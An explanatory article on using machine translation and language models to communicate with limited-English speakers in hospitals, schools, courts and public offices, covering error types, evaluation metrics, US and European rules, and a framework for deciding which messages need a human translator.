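# AI translation and interpreting for non-native speakers in schools, hospitals, courts and public offices

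## What a machine translator does in a public office

Machine translation is the translation of written text by software, either a system built only for translation or a general language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Schools, hospitals, courts, police forces and benefit offices use it to write to people who do not speak the local language well, and to read their replies. Translators call the original text and its language the source, and the translated text and its language the target. Interpreting carries speech from one language to another during a conversation, though interpreting software usually converts the speech to text and translates that. The professional standard for both jobs is a qualified translator or interpreter, whose skill has been tested and who has duties of accuracy, completeness, impartiality and confidentiality.

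### Who needs language help, and what they got before

In 2025 about 74.2 million people aged five and over in the United States spoke a language other than English at home, according to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, and 63.1% of them said they spoke English "very well". American agencies describe the other 27.4 million or so, about one person in twelve, as having limited English proficiency. The Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024* defines this group as everyone who rates their own spoken English as "well", "not well" or "not at all", so some of them will get through a parents' evening comfortably and struggle only with a consent form.

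According to ONS's *Language, England and Wales* (2022), 880,000 people in England and Wales could not speak English well at the 2021 census, and 161,000 could not speak it at all (in Wales, English or Welsh). Adding those who answered "well", to match the American definition, brings the total to about 2.9 million, or 5% of the population aged three and over. The match is rough because the census asked only people with another main language how well they spoke English.

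Before translation software, institutions had several ways of communicating with people who didn't speak the local language well, and their quality was very uneven. A large hospital or court could employ interpreters or pay for a telephone line that connects one on request. Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez (2026), in *Reaching multilingual communities*, cite a study from a decade ago that found British hospitals relying on bilingual staff, patients' relatives and improvised workarounds. A relative may soften a diagnosis, or may be the person the patient needs to talk about. İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, suspect that in some cases nobody dealt with the language barrier at all. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, point out that professional translation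 of documents in American health care is expensive and patchy, with gaps for less common languages and for papers that staff write in a hurry, such as hospital discharge instructions.

Staff have filled those gaps with whatever was on their phones and computers. İlkılıç and her co-authors surveyed 449 Finnish public employees in autumn 2025, none of them translators by job title, and 82% had used automatic translation to get past a language barrier at work. Of those users, 61.7% had used it to communicate with the public, and 82.9% had made their own decision to use it. A chatbot had been used by 52.4%, compared with only 10% in a British survey a year or so earlier. The Finnish survey spread through personal networks and drew many regulators and police officers, so its figures are not rates for the country's public sector. In a much smaller survey in the English West Midlands by Orrego-Carmona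 and colleagues, 19 of 34 people in charities, community groups and local government said they used machine translation for lack of a better alternative, and 11 said it served their purpose well. For many offices, then, the realistic alternative to machine translation is a relative who interprets or no help at all, and a fair judgement has to take that into account.

### One label, one missing word

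A pharmacist might use a machine translator to put the instruction "Do not take these tablets on an empty stomach" into Spanish. A correct translation is "No tome estas pastillas con el estómago vacío". If the software drops the "No", the sentence is still grammatical Spanish, but it tells the patient to take the tablets on an empty stomach.

Evaluators have long judged translations separately on fluency and adequacy. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction back to 1993. Fluency is whether the translation reads as well-formed, natural language, and adequacy is how much of the source's meaning it keeps. The faulty label is perfectly fluent but fails on adequacy, even though it has seven of the correct version's eight words. A translation can also be adequate without being fluent. "Tablets these no take with stomach empty" is badly worded,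 but it would harm nobody because the warning is still clear.

A pharmacist who knows no Spanish can try back-translation, which means translating the output back into English and comparing it with the original. Here the result should be "Take these tablets on an empty stomach", which makes the missing word obvious. Back-translation can also add errors or happen to correct one in the Spanish, so a matching result is weaker evidence than it looks. Post-editing, in which a qualified translator corrects the machine's text before anyone uses it, is the stronger remedy. The translator needs to check the Spanish against the English, because a Spanish-speaking colleague who saw only the label and was asked only whether it read well would approve it.

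Translating the same label into Tagalog has a further difficulty, because Tagalog is a lower-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train software on, however many people speak it. Anyaegbuna and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Tagalog is low-resource by this measure, although two million people in the United States speak it or Filipino, its close relative, at home, more than any other language there except English, Spanish and Chinese. Fewer people there speak Vietnamese at home, yet it is high-resource. Software tends to do worse in languages with less training text, and the amount of text is not the only reason.

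### Messages going out, accounts coming in

Pharmacy labels, school letters about trips and court notices of hearings are outgoing messages. The institution wrote the original and knows what it meant, it can reword the text before translating, and one careful translation may serve thousands of people. If the translation is wrong, the reader suffers the consequences and usually has no way to suspect the error. People may never notice the mistake, or may notice it only when someone arrives on the wrong day.

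Machine translation is also used on accounts that people give to an office, such as a patient's symptoms, a parent's email or a victim's statement. In these cases, the only person who knows what the original meant cannot read the translation. If a patient writes "No tomé las pastillas" ("I did not take the tablets") and the translation reads "I took the tablets", the nurse acts on the error and may copy it into the record as the patient's own statement. In asylum cases, such an error can decide a claim. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues describe research by Deborah Giustini, published in 2024, on women seeking asylum in the United Kingdom as written questionnaires replaced interviews with an interpreter. Officials came to doubt applicants whose later interviews did not agree with machine translations of what they had written earlier.

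Public employees use machine translation both to read other languages and to write in them. Among the Finnish users, 60.2% used it to write emails or chat messages, 56.4% to read foreign-language texts and 41.7% to publish or share information. Research covers the two directions less evenly. Anyaegbuna's team, for example, tested only translation out of English, and warns that results may differ for translation into English.

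Officials generally cannot check a machine translation of an outgoing message because they cannot read the target language. İlkılıç and colleagues found that staff made considerable use of machine translation between languages they partly knew, such as Finnish and English, where some checking is possible. But 14.1% listed Finnish into Russian, and only six people in the survey reported any knowledge of Russian.

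A museum experiment that Xiao and colleagues ran in Washington gives reason to doubt that incoming accounts are easier to handle, even though the official can read the translation. The 452 participants followed a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the building. Each saw four of her messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The faulty translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes.

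Participants with strong Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning, and both they and the people with no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. The people with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy English, which native English speakers had picked out in an earlier test of the material. Only 36 participants had strong Spanish and 63 had none, the researchers made up the messages, and the answers had no consequences. A caseworker deciding a real claim might read more carefully. Still, Xiao's team suggest that people relied on bad translations more because they had no method for judging them than because they trusted them, and that explanation applies quite well to an office.

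### How the software arrives at a sentence

Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez (2022) explain modern neural machine translation as arithmetic. The software turns a sentence into numbers, adds to them and multiplies them by thousands or millions of other numbers, and turns the result back into words. Training adjusts those other numbers until the words come out right. Dedicated translation systems and language models both work this way, but their makers train them to do different things. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025) explains this difference in detail.

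To build a dedicated translation system, engineers collect millions of sentences that people have already translated, from parliamentary proceedings, news and film subtitles. The system translates each source sentence, and the training procedure compares the result with the human translation and adjusts the system slightly. When someone uses the trained system, one part of the network, the encoder, converts the source sentence into numbers. Another part, the decoder, builds the translation piece by piece, drawing at each step on those numbers and on the words it has already produced. The user can do little more than enter a sentence and choose a language.

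A language model instead learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it in English. Nobody tells it which passages are translations of each other. It picks up translation partly from pages where a sentence and its equivalent appear close together, which researchers call incidental bilingualism. Balashov suspects that it also learns by connecting separate texts on the same subject in different languages, a hypothesis he says still needs testing. To translate the label, the user types an instruction and the English sentence, and the model continues the text with the likeliest next words, which are the Spanish translation.

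Because the instruction is in ordinary language, a user can also specify a formal tone, supply a list of approved terms, ask what a word means or request a simpler version. Simplifying is most useful when it is done to the source text before translation. If asked to put the label in plain words, a model might offer "Take these tablets after a meal". The pharmacist can read and approve that wording, and it contains no "not" that the translation could drop. If the model simplifies and translates in one step, the pharmacist never sees the simplified text in a language they can judge.

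The drawback of this flexibility is that small changes in the wording of a request can change the translation, and a model may ignore an instruction or add remarks of its own. According to Balashov, dedicated systems tend to garble a phrase or omit part of the source, while language models rarely produce garble but are more likely to insert fluent text that the source never contained. Either kind of system could produce the faulty label. Content filters on commercial models can also block a translation, as happened with two of 704 medical translations in Anyaegbuna's study, probably because of anatomical or disease terms.

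*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes language models as having surpassed older translation systems in general quality, partly because they can use a whole document as context. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a language model as the judge to rank the entries in this year's contest at WMT, the main machine translation conference. General-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 come near the top and small open models near the bottom. The low ranking of small models matters to offices that run one on their own computers to keep personal data in the building. *Finding the Translation Switch* reports a hallucination rate (the rate of invented content) of 19.15% for one such model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Further training on 20,000 selected examples reduced the rate to 0.90%.

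### What the automatic scores compare

Human judges are slow and, for many languages, hard to find, so researchers mostly report automatic scores. BLEU counts how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also appear in a reference, normally a professional translation of the same text, and lowers the score if the output is too short. LaBSE converts two texts, in the same language or different ones, into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and measures how close the lists are, with 1 as a perfect match. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, uses the source, the output and a reference to predict the score a human judge would give.

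The label contains the kind of error that BLEU can miss. With the correct Spanish sentence as the reference and capitals ignored, the faulty version scores about 87 out of 100. It is the correct sentence without its first word, so every run of words in it also occurs in the reference, and the only deduction is for length, seven words against eight. Anyaegbuna and colleagues count anything above 50 as strong agreement. "No ingiera estos comprimidos en ayunas", a safe way of saying the same thing, scores zero because it shares only one word with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over whole documents, which evens out such extremes but also hides the dropped "not".

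LaBSE is much less affected by a change of wording, but Anyaegbuna's team warn that scores of this type may still miss the difference between "take" and "do not take". They used LaBSE mainly to compare English originals with back-translations. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 when machine-translated back into English, while those by the language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.987. The most likely reason is that the model keeps closer to the English phrasing, so more of that phrasing remains after back-translation. A patient might well prefer the professional translation despite its lower score.

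Scores that use a reference also depend on the reference being right. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks nine translation systems against clean references and again against deliberately damaged ones. Most kinds of damage hardly changed the order, but swapping names and other entities made two of the tested scores reverse the order of 8 of the 36 possible pairs of systems. Reversals like these could lead an office to choose the wrong supplier.

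Developers have begun to move away from these measures. The AI company Cohere reports in *North Small Translate* (2026) that xCOMET, a successor to COMET, no longer tracks human judgement well. Cohere instead has a strong language model score adequacy and fluency separately, without a reference translation, and then averages the two scores. An official comparing products should ask for both scores, because the faulty label would get full marks for fluency and none for adequacy, and still average half marks.

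## Deciding which messages a machine may carry

Even with reliable scores, an office would still have to decide which messages to give the software, because an error rate that is tolerable in reminders is dangerous in prescriptions. Staff mostly make this decision alone. The Finnish employees usually decided for themselves to use machine translation, and *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings* describes the same pattern among health workers, with wide individual use and little formal guidance. In September 2025, researchers at Harvard and Stanford wrote that no federal or professional body had issued detailed guidance on translating medical text with language models, according to *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare*, an article on the translation industry news site Slator. Such guidance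 would mostly have to address five questions.

### Five questions for each message

1. What happens if the message is wrong? The official should picture the worst plausible error, such as a missing "not", a wrong date or a dose ten times too high. Someone who turns up on the wrong day for a library tour loses an afternoon, while someone who doubles a blood thinner may bleed to death.

2. Can anyone undo the mistake? Somebody has to notice it in time. A clinic can rebook a missed check-up. A tenant who misses an appeal deadline may lose the right to appeal, and often learns of the error only afterwards.

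3. How long would a human take, and how long can the message wait? *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* puts the fastest professional translation of such papers at 90 to 120 minutes, in exceptional cases, and the usual wait at several days. An interpreter on the telephone can often go through a page with the reader much sooner. If the office can foresee the message, a translator can prepare it months ahead, and the wait on the day is nil.

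4. Can the reader ask back? A number that reaches someone who speaks the reader's language lets her query an instruction that looks odd. The faulty Spanish pharmacy label looks perfectly normal, so she would have no reason to call. A helpline therefore makes a low-risk message safer and does little for a dangerous one.

5. Has anyone tested this software, in this language, on this kind of text? A supplier's list of supported languages is no test. Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had the hospital's translators read phrases that Google Translate and ChatGPT had translated, without showing them the English. Both tools had produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The experiment was small, but any hospital with a translation team could copy it.

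If an error could do serious or lasting harm, a qualified translator should review the text before it goes out, however well the software scores. If a delay would do more harm than an error, the office should send the machine translation at once, with a warning that it may contain errors, and have a translator check it straight afterwards. If the worst an error could cause is a nuisance that somebody can put right, the office may send the machine translation without review, provided that the software has passed a test in that language and the reader has someone to ask. If the software has not been tested in the language, even a harmless message needs a translator or a prepared text.

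### Better than nothing, or worse than an interpreter

Much of the disagreement over machine translation in public services is about what to compare it with. Supporters compare it with no help, and they have evidence that people often get none. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in that language. Supporters argue that the other 92% would have benefited from an imperfect translation, and that insisting on a perfect one leaves them with instructions in English.

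Critics compare machine translation with the qualified interpreter whom the law promises. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), two linguists and a social worker who works with refugees, argue in *LLMs in the Real World* that comparing it with no help at all can make a step backwards look generous. They visited a 911 centre in Ohio that had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages through machine translation. The city already supplied interpreters for voice calls, about 4,000 times in 2024, and the centre's staff preferred voice calls because they learn more from a caller's tone and background noise. A local news report said that residents could now text in their own language instead of relying on interpreters. Anyone who did so would have replaced a human interpreter with software for which the centre had no evaluation data. Two of Downing's colleagues tried the service in Arabic and Nepali,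 and both had difficulties.

Whether a machine translation is better than no message depends on how often it is seriously wrong and how the harm of a wrong message compares with the value of a correct one. Let V be the value to the reader of a correct message and H the harm a wrong one does, both measured against receiving nothing, and let e be the chance that the translation is seriously wrong. The machine's version is worth V − e(V + H) on average, so it is better than no message when e is less than V/(V + H). If a wrong message does as much harm as a correct one does good, software that is seriously wrong almost half the time is still better than no message. If a wrong message does 99 times as much harm, the software must be seriously wrong in fewer than one message in a hundred.

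A human translator makes fewer errors but takes longer. The machine is the better choice only if the value lost by waiting exceeds the difference between their error rates multiplied by (V + H). Suppose V is 1 and H is 9, and the machine makes a serious error in 5% of messages and the translator in 1%. Using the machine is better than sending nothing, since 5% is under the limit of 10%. It is better than using the translator only if waiting would destroy more than 40% of the message's value. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, but a machine translation can be much better than nothing and still be the wrong choice.

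The supporters' comparison is right when no qualified person can reach the reader before the message loses its value, and the machine takes nobody's place. An example is a nurse discharging a patient at three in the morning, when the telephone service has no interpreter for the patient's language. The critics' comparison is right when a qualified person is within reach, or when whoever is deciding controls whether one will be available. A hospital manager drawing up next year's budget cannot use the nurse's argument that nobody is available, because the budget partly causes the shortage of translators.

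A patient given a sheet only in English knows that she has not understood it, and may show it to a neighbour who can read it. A fluent mistranslation gives her no sign that anything is wrong. Printing the English beside the translation costs almost nothing and means a neighbour could still catch the error.

### What American law requires in late 2026

Americans with limited English have less assurance of getting the interpreter critics have in mind than they did two years ago. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including those of most American schools, hospitals and police forces. The statute does not mention language, but federal agencies long treated failing to serve people with limited English as a form of national-origin discrimination. From 2000, Executive Order 13166 also required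 the agencies to improve access to their own programmes.

President Trump's Executive Order 14224 of 1 March 2025 made English the official language and revoked the 2000 order, as the Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* explains. In July 2025 the Attorney General sent a memo to all federal agencies. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to 'Non-Essential Language Services'* reports that, under the memo, agencies should consider which programmes to run only in English, mark the English version as the authoritative one, and consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money. The Attorney General also argued in the memo that language ability is not the same as national origin, and that Title VI therefore protects it only when an office uses language as a cover for discrimination.

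FedScoop, a news site on government technology, pointed out that the memo never explained what responsible use meant. The government's own online translation guide, quoted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, told agencies to have a competent human translator check every translation. On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department issued further guidance, and Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes its central line: "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English". The public has until 11 January to comment, according to Williams's *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (2026).

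The order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that they do not change the duties of bodies that receive federal funding, such as state and local health departments.

A less conspicuous change does affect those bodies. Title VI regulations used to forbid practices with discriminatory effects, regardless of intent. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private individuals have been unable to sue over such effects, so only the government could act on them, as the National Law Review explains. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this ban from its regulations in December 2025, the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in July 2026.

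If a county health department drops its interpreters to save money and Spanish speakers lose services, HHS can no longer act on that result alone, as it once could. It now has to find intent to discriminate, though it will still weigh statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The Justice Department stated in April 2025 that refusing language help can be evidence of national-origin discrimination in some circumstances. There are also fewer people to investigate complaints. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its attorneys between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to Walk (2026) in *Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report. Schools have further duties, including under special-education law, although the administration now calls some protections for English learners unenforceable, as Modan (2026) reported in *Trump administration*.

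Health care has the firmest rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bars discrimination in health programmes, and its language provisions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, technical or non-literal. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a law firm's review, concludes that many health documents will meet at least one of these conditions. The rule also forbids hospitals to rely on a patient's child to interpret, except as a stopgap in an emergency, and its limits on untrained adults are almost as strict, so a hospital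 cannot justify its software by showing that it interprets better than a patient's child.

The review rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced on 1 June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, and its July change was to the Title VI regulations, which are separate.

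In 2024 HHS declined a request that the rule require human review of every machine translation. In a letter that December, it accepted that in an emergency the translator may have to check the text afterwards, "as soon as practicable", and advised hospitals to warn patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors. Nguyen calls this a narrow exception.

There is a case for loosening the rule further. HHS justified it with a literature review in which every study had found error rates too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. Newer models have since overtaken the software those studies tested. UCSF's *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* presents the rule and the unsettled question of who is liable for a bad translation as barriers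 to a technology that could make patients feel more included. Better software weakens the case for reviewing a text merely because it is complex, technical or non-literal. But the rule also requires review when a text is critical to someone's rights or when accuracy is essential, because of the harm an error could do, and that harm is no less severe when errors are rarer. Anyone arguing for dropping the review of discharge papers would have to show, for each language, that the error rate is now low enough for the harm at stake.

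### Rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers officials less help in sorting messages. It places its strictest duties on listed "high-risk" uses of software, such as deciding who receives public benefits and assessing asylum claims, and translation is not listed. Its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work in those fields that can stay outside the high-risk class. An asylum office could therefore treat its translation tool as low-risk, although a translation error in an applicant's first statement may later count against them. *Healthcare providers' use and acceptance of translation technologies* suggests that clinical tools may come within the Act where they affect communication about care.

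NHS England took a blunter approach in its 2018 guidance on interpreting and translation in primary care, which advised against automatic online translators such as Google Translate because nobody could assure the quality of the translations. This advice is easy to apply, but it treats an appointment reminder the same as a chemotherapy leaflet.

### Judging a translation by what readers understand

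All of these rules rest on somebody's estimate of how often the software makes mistakes and how much they matter. *Artificial intelligence translation in healthcare*, published in BMJ Health Care Informatics in February 2026 by Anyaegbuna and eight other Stanford researchers, proposes replacing the estimate with proof. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, the researchers think the right measure is whether patients understand and stay safe. A translation can be linguistically perfect and still fail because its vocabulary is too hard. The test would be whether patients can read their discharge instructions and then pick out the safe things to do.

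The tool would have to pass a non-inferiority test against certified human translation, which checks whether one method is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose 80% of patients understand the professional version and the margin is 5 percentage points. The tool passes only if the results make it very unlikely that fewer than 75% of patients would understand its version. By the standard formula, a study needs about 1,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a tool that is as good as the professional. A margin of 2 points, which might suit instructions for a dangerous drug, requires about 6,300 per group.

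The evidence required would depend on the risk. For well-studied combinations of language and model, such as Spanish and GPT-4o, hospitals could skip the initial research and focus on monitoring. New applications, high-risk uses and languages with little digital text would need a study by an independent body before any patient relied on the tool. Researchers would enter every study in a public register, like the one for clinical trials, to stop anyone from publishing only favourable results and to let small rural hospitals use evidence gathered elsewhere.

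Existing evidence mostly falls short of this standard. In their separate test of 704 translations, Anyaegbuna and colleagues found no significant difference between high-resource and low-resource languages on LaBSE, which scores how well back-translations match the English. High-resource languages scored significantly higher on COMET, which compares the output with professional translations (0.879 against 0.837). The researchers warn that the LaBSE result does not prove that both groups of languages were translated equally well, which would take a non-inferiority test. No patients took part in the test.

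*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, a randomised study in London, gave 121 healthy adults who spoke Bengali or Sylheti either a professional or a machine translation of a booklet about cancer drugs. The machine translation had 11 errors that changed the meaning, and the professional translation had one. Only 19 readers (15.7%) understood what the treatment was meant to achieve, and the type of translation made no difference. This is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. The booklet was probably too hard for nearly everyone in either version, which left little room for a worse translation to lower the score, and the errors may have concerned matters that this question did not cover. Software could pass a comparison like this one even if few readers understood its translation, so the standard should also require a minimum level of understanding.

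The proposal's other weakness is cost. It requires the most evidence for languages in which 6,300 readers will be hardest to find, and speakers of those languages are often the least likely to get a human translator. A shared register spreads the expense but doesn't make the readers easier to find. Results also go out of date, because a finding about GPT-4o may not hold for the model that replaces it. For now, a hospital with Somali-speaking patients will have no such study to consult and should treat the language as untested.

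### Six messages

For a reader of Spanish, in which the office has tested its software, the answers might come out like this:

| Message | If it is wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Can it wait for a human? | Can the reader ask back? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Patient comes on the wrong day | Yes, by rebooking | Yes | Yes | Machine alone |
| School closure tomorrow | Child waits at a locked gate | Usually | Not overnight | Barely, the lines are busy | Prepared text, machine for extra details |
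| Notice to boil tap water | Families fall ill | No | No | Barely | Prepared text, or machine now and translator straight after |
| New dose of a blood thinner | Bleeding or a clot | Often not | Yes, for an interpreter by phone | Yes, before leaving | Qualified human first |
| Refusal of a benefit | Lost income, missed appeal | Sometimes | Yes, for days | With difficulty | Translator reviews before posting |
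| Patient's message about symptoms | Nurse misses an emergency | Often not | Not for the first reading | The nurse can | Machine to sort, interpreter before any decision |

An appointment reminder is safe for a machine to translate because its only important details are the date, time and place, which the booking system can insert after translation, using numerals for the date and time. If the clinic adds "do not eat for eight hours beforehand", the message becomes a medical instruction and needs a translator. Officials should therefore sort messages by their riskiest sentence, not by the name of the document. For a language such as Somali, a clinic can use one reviewed reminder, with blanks for the details, for years.

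School closures and water warnings are urgent but foreseeable, so a district or water company can have them translated in advance. If it has not, an unreviewed machine translation is justified for the water warning, even in a language in which nobody has tested the software. A parent who misses a closure notice will be inconvenienced by a locked gate, but a family that misses the water warning will drink the water, so delay would do more harm than most translation errors. The office can reduce the risk by writing "Boil water before you drink it" instead of "Do not drink the water unless you have boiled it", which becomes dangerous if the software drops the "not".

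In the blood thinner case, a hospital cannot fairly compare the machine with no help if it can reach an interpreter by phone. Jue recommends that staff go through the discharge instructions in front of the patient, with a qualified interpreter on the phone or video. Meanwhile, a machine can draft the written sheet, but the Section 1557 rule requires a translator to review it.

The benefit refusal is the message most likely to be left to a machine by mistake, because it looks like a form letter. The agency chooses when to post it, so urgency is no excuse, and the appeal period can start when the translated letter goes out. A translator can do the standard paragraphs on appeal rights once, but the reason for the refusal is new each time, and the claimant needs it to contest the decision. An American state agency that sent an unreviewed machine translation might well break no federal rule, so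 the five questions set a stricter standard here than the law does.

When a patient writes to a nurse in Spanish, the nurse reads the translation and can ask the patient about anything unclear. Machine translation is good enough for deciding which messages to open first, if the nurse treats unclear ones as urgent. Before changing a treatment, the nurse should call the patient with an interpreter on the line. The record should keep the patient's own words next to the translation, so that someone who reads Spanish can later find an error such as a missing "no".

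## Translating a document into a widely used language

A document needs the same preparation whether an official will use the machine translation as it is or a translator will correct it. The writer tidies the original, protects names and numbers from being changed, and tells the software which terms to use and who will read the translation. Most evidence on whether this helps comes from discharge instructions that doctors type in emergency departments. These mix drug names, dates and warnings with hurried typing, much as a caseworker's letter might, but the error rates may be different in a housing office.

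### The errors of 2019

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians assessed each of the 647 sentences. They judged 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones accurate, whereas an older study had found only 60% of Google's Spanish accurate. They also judged that 15 of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) could significantly harm a patient.

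Patients take home a whole sheet, so the percentage of sentences with harmful errors understates the risk. The average sheet had between six and seven sentences. If harmful errors were spread randomly across sentences, about one in seven Spanish sheets and two in five Chinese sheets contained at least one.

One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning the patient should stop taking it for now. This became an instruction to keep the medicine in Spanish and to keep taking it in Chinese, and the clinicians rated both errors life-threatening. In Chinese, "ED", for emergency department, became "education department". Another doctor mistyped "low back strain" as "low back stain", and the translation referred to a patch on the back.

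### Cleaning up the English

When translating into Spanish, Google Translate made errors in 20% of sentences that contained a spelling or grammar mistake, compared with 7% of other sentences. For Chinese, the figures were 41% and 18%. After adjusting for other features of the sentences, Khoong and colleagues estimated that such mistakes were associated with 2.6 times the odds of a translation error in both languages. Harmful errors were also more common in Spanish when the sheet was written above an eighth-grade reading level, and in Chinese when the sentence contained medical terms. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024) again linked grammar mistakes to Google's errors in 50 real sheets.

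Neither study compared translations of the same sheet before and after tidying, so the two studies are evidence that messy sentences are mistranslated more often, but only indirect evidence that tidying them helps. Newer software can often guess what a typing error meant, but no software can be relied on to correct "stain" to "strain", which the doctor who wrote it can do in seconds.

Suppose a doctor types: "Hold kidney med til seen by renal. F/u w PCP 3/4. Return to ED if you pass out." A version suitable for translation would be: "Stop taking your kidney medicine today. Your kidney doctor will tell you when to start again. See your family doctor on Thursday 4 March 2027. If you faint, come back to the emergency department." It is longer because it spells out what the doctor shortened. The doctor can save words by leaving out whatever the patient does not need, such as a list of normal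 test results.

A language model can do this rewriting. Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tried 21 ways of rewriting English before translating it into German, Russian and Chinese. Simplification worked best, raising the average automatic quality score (maximum 1) from 0.868 to 0.891 for Russian and by about 0.01 for German and Chinese. But the easier a rewrite was to translate, the more of the original meaning it tended to lose.

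The scores rose further when software estimated the quality of both translations and used the rewrite only if its translation looked better. The software kept the original for 22% to 30% of passages. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* that simply asking a model to rewrite the source can make the translation worse, particularly with small models. The doctor should therefore read and approve the simplified English before anyone translates it.

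### Names, doses and dates

Software may translate the name of a medicine. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Estee Wu and colleagues had hospital translators check AI translations of four short sheets into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The Albanian and Portuguese translators wanted the medicine's name left in English so that the patient could identify it at an American pharmacy. One Albanian version of a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy translated "dates" as "appointments", and another version dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate".

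Rao, McGee and Seideman, in *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, found that Google mistranslated "account" into Russian as "invoice", so parents were told to come to the front desk for an invoice. A reviewer also objected that an office's hours had changed from "5 p.m." to "17:00". Plenty of Russian readers would prefer 17:00, so an office should decide which format it wants and tell the software.

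It is safest to write the drug's name as it appears on the box, the dose in figures with its unit, and the month as a word, since 3/4 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to most other people. Someone who cannot read the translation can still check each name, dose and telephone number against the English, provided that both use the same digits. This takes a minute and catches a missing zero, but not "on" swapped for "off". None of these hospital teams measured how much such precautions help, but they take little effort and would prevent errors that reviewers have found.

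### Terms and readers

A glossary lists an office's own terms with the translation it wants for each. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) gives the best evidence for using one, although the texts were not from public offices. Without a glossary, the translation systems produced the exact preferred term in 70% to 74% of cases in one collection and 78% to 80% in another. With one, the rates were 78% to 90% and 85% to 89%. Without a glossary, the systems often had the right term available but used another. But a glossary also removes some of the variation in wording that human translators use.

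Hospital glossaries should start with the words that reviewers complain about. Wu's translators criticised how every tool translated "PCP" (primary care physician, the patient's family doctor), and the Portuguese translator noted that Microsoft Copilot used a phrase for "emergency department" that is uncommon in Brazil. A glossary entry could require "pronto-socorro" instead.

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Melissa Martos and colleagues describe how Seattle Children's Hospital gave a Microsoft translation system 1,917 of its own professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Certified bilingual staff compared translations the system produced with and without these documents, and preferred those produced with them only in Vietnamese. The staff looked at just two sheets per language, but the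 result gives an office no reason to start with more than a list of terms.

The instruction to a language model can also describe the reader, for example: "Translate this into Spanish for a patient from Guatemala who left school at twelve. Keep drug names and numbers as they are. Use the terms listed below. Add nothing and leave nothing out." The last sentence matters because models sometimes invent text. When Rao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 in May 2023, it replaced the closing paragraph of a handout on circumcision with invented text in both the Russian and Vietnamese translations.

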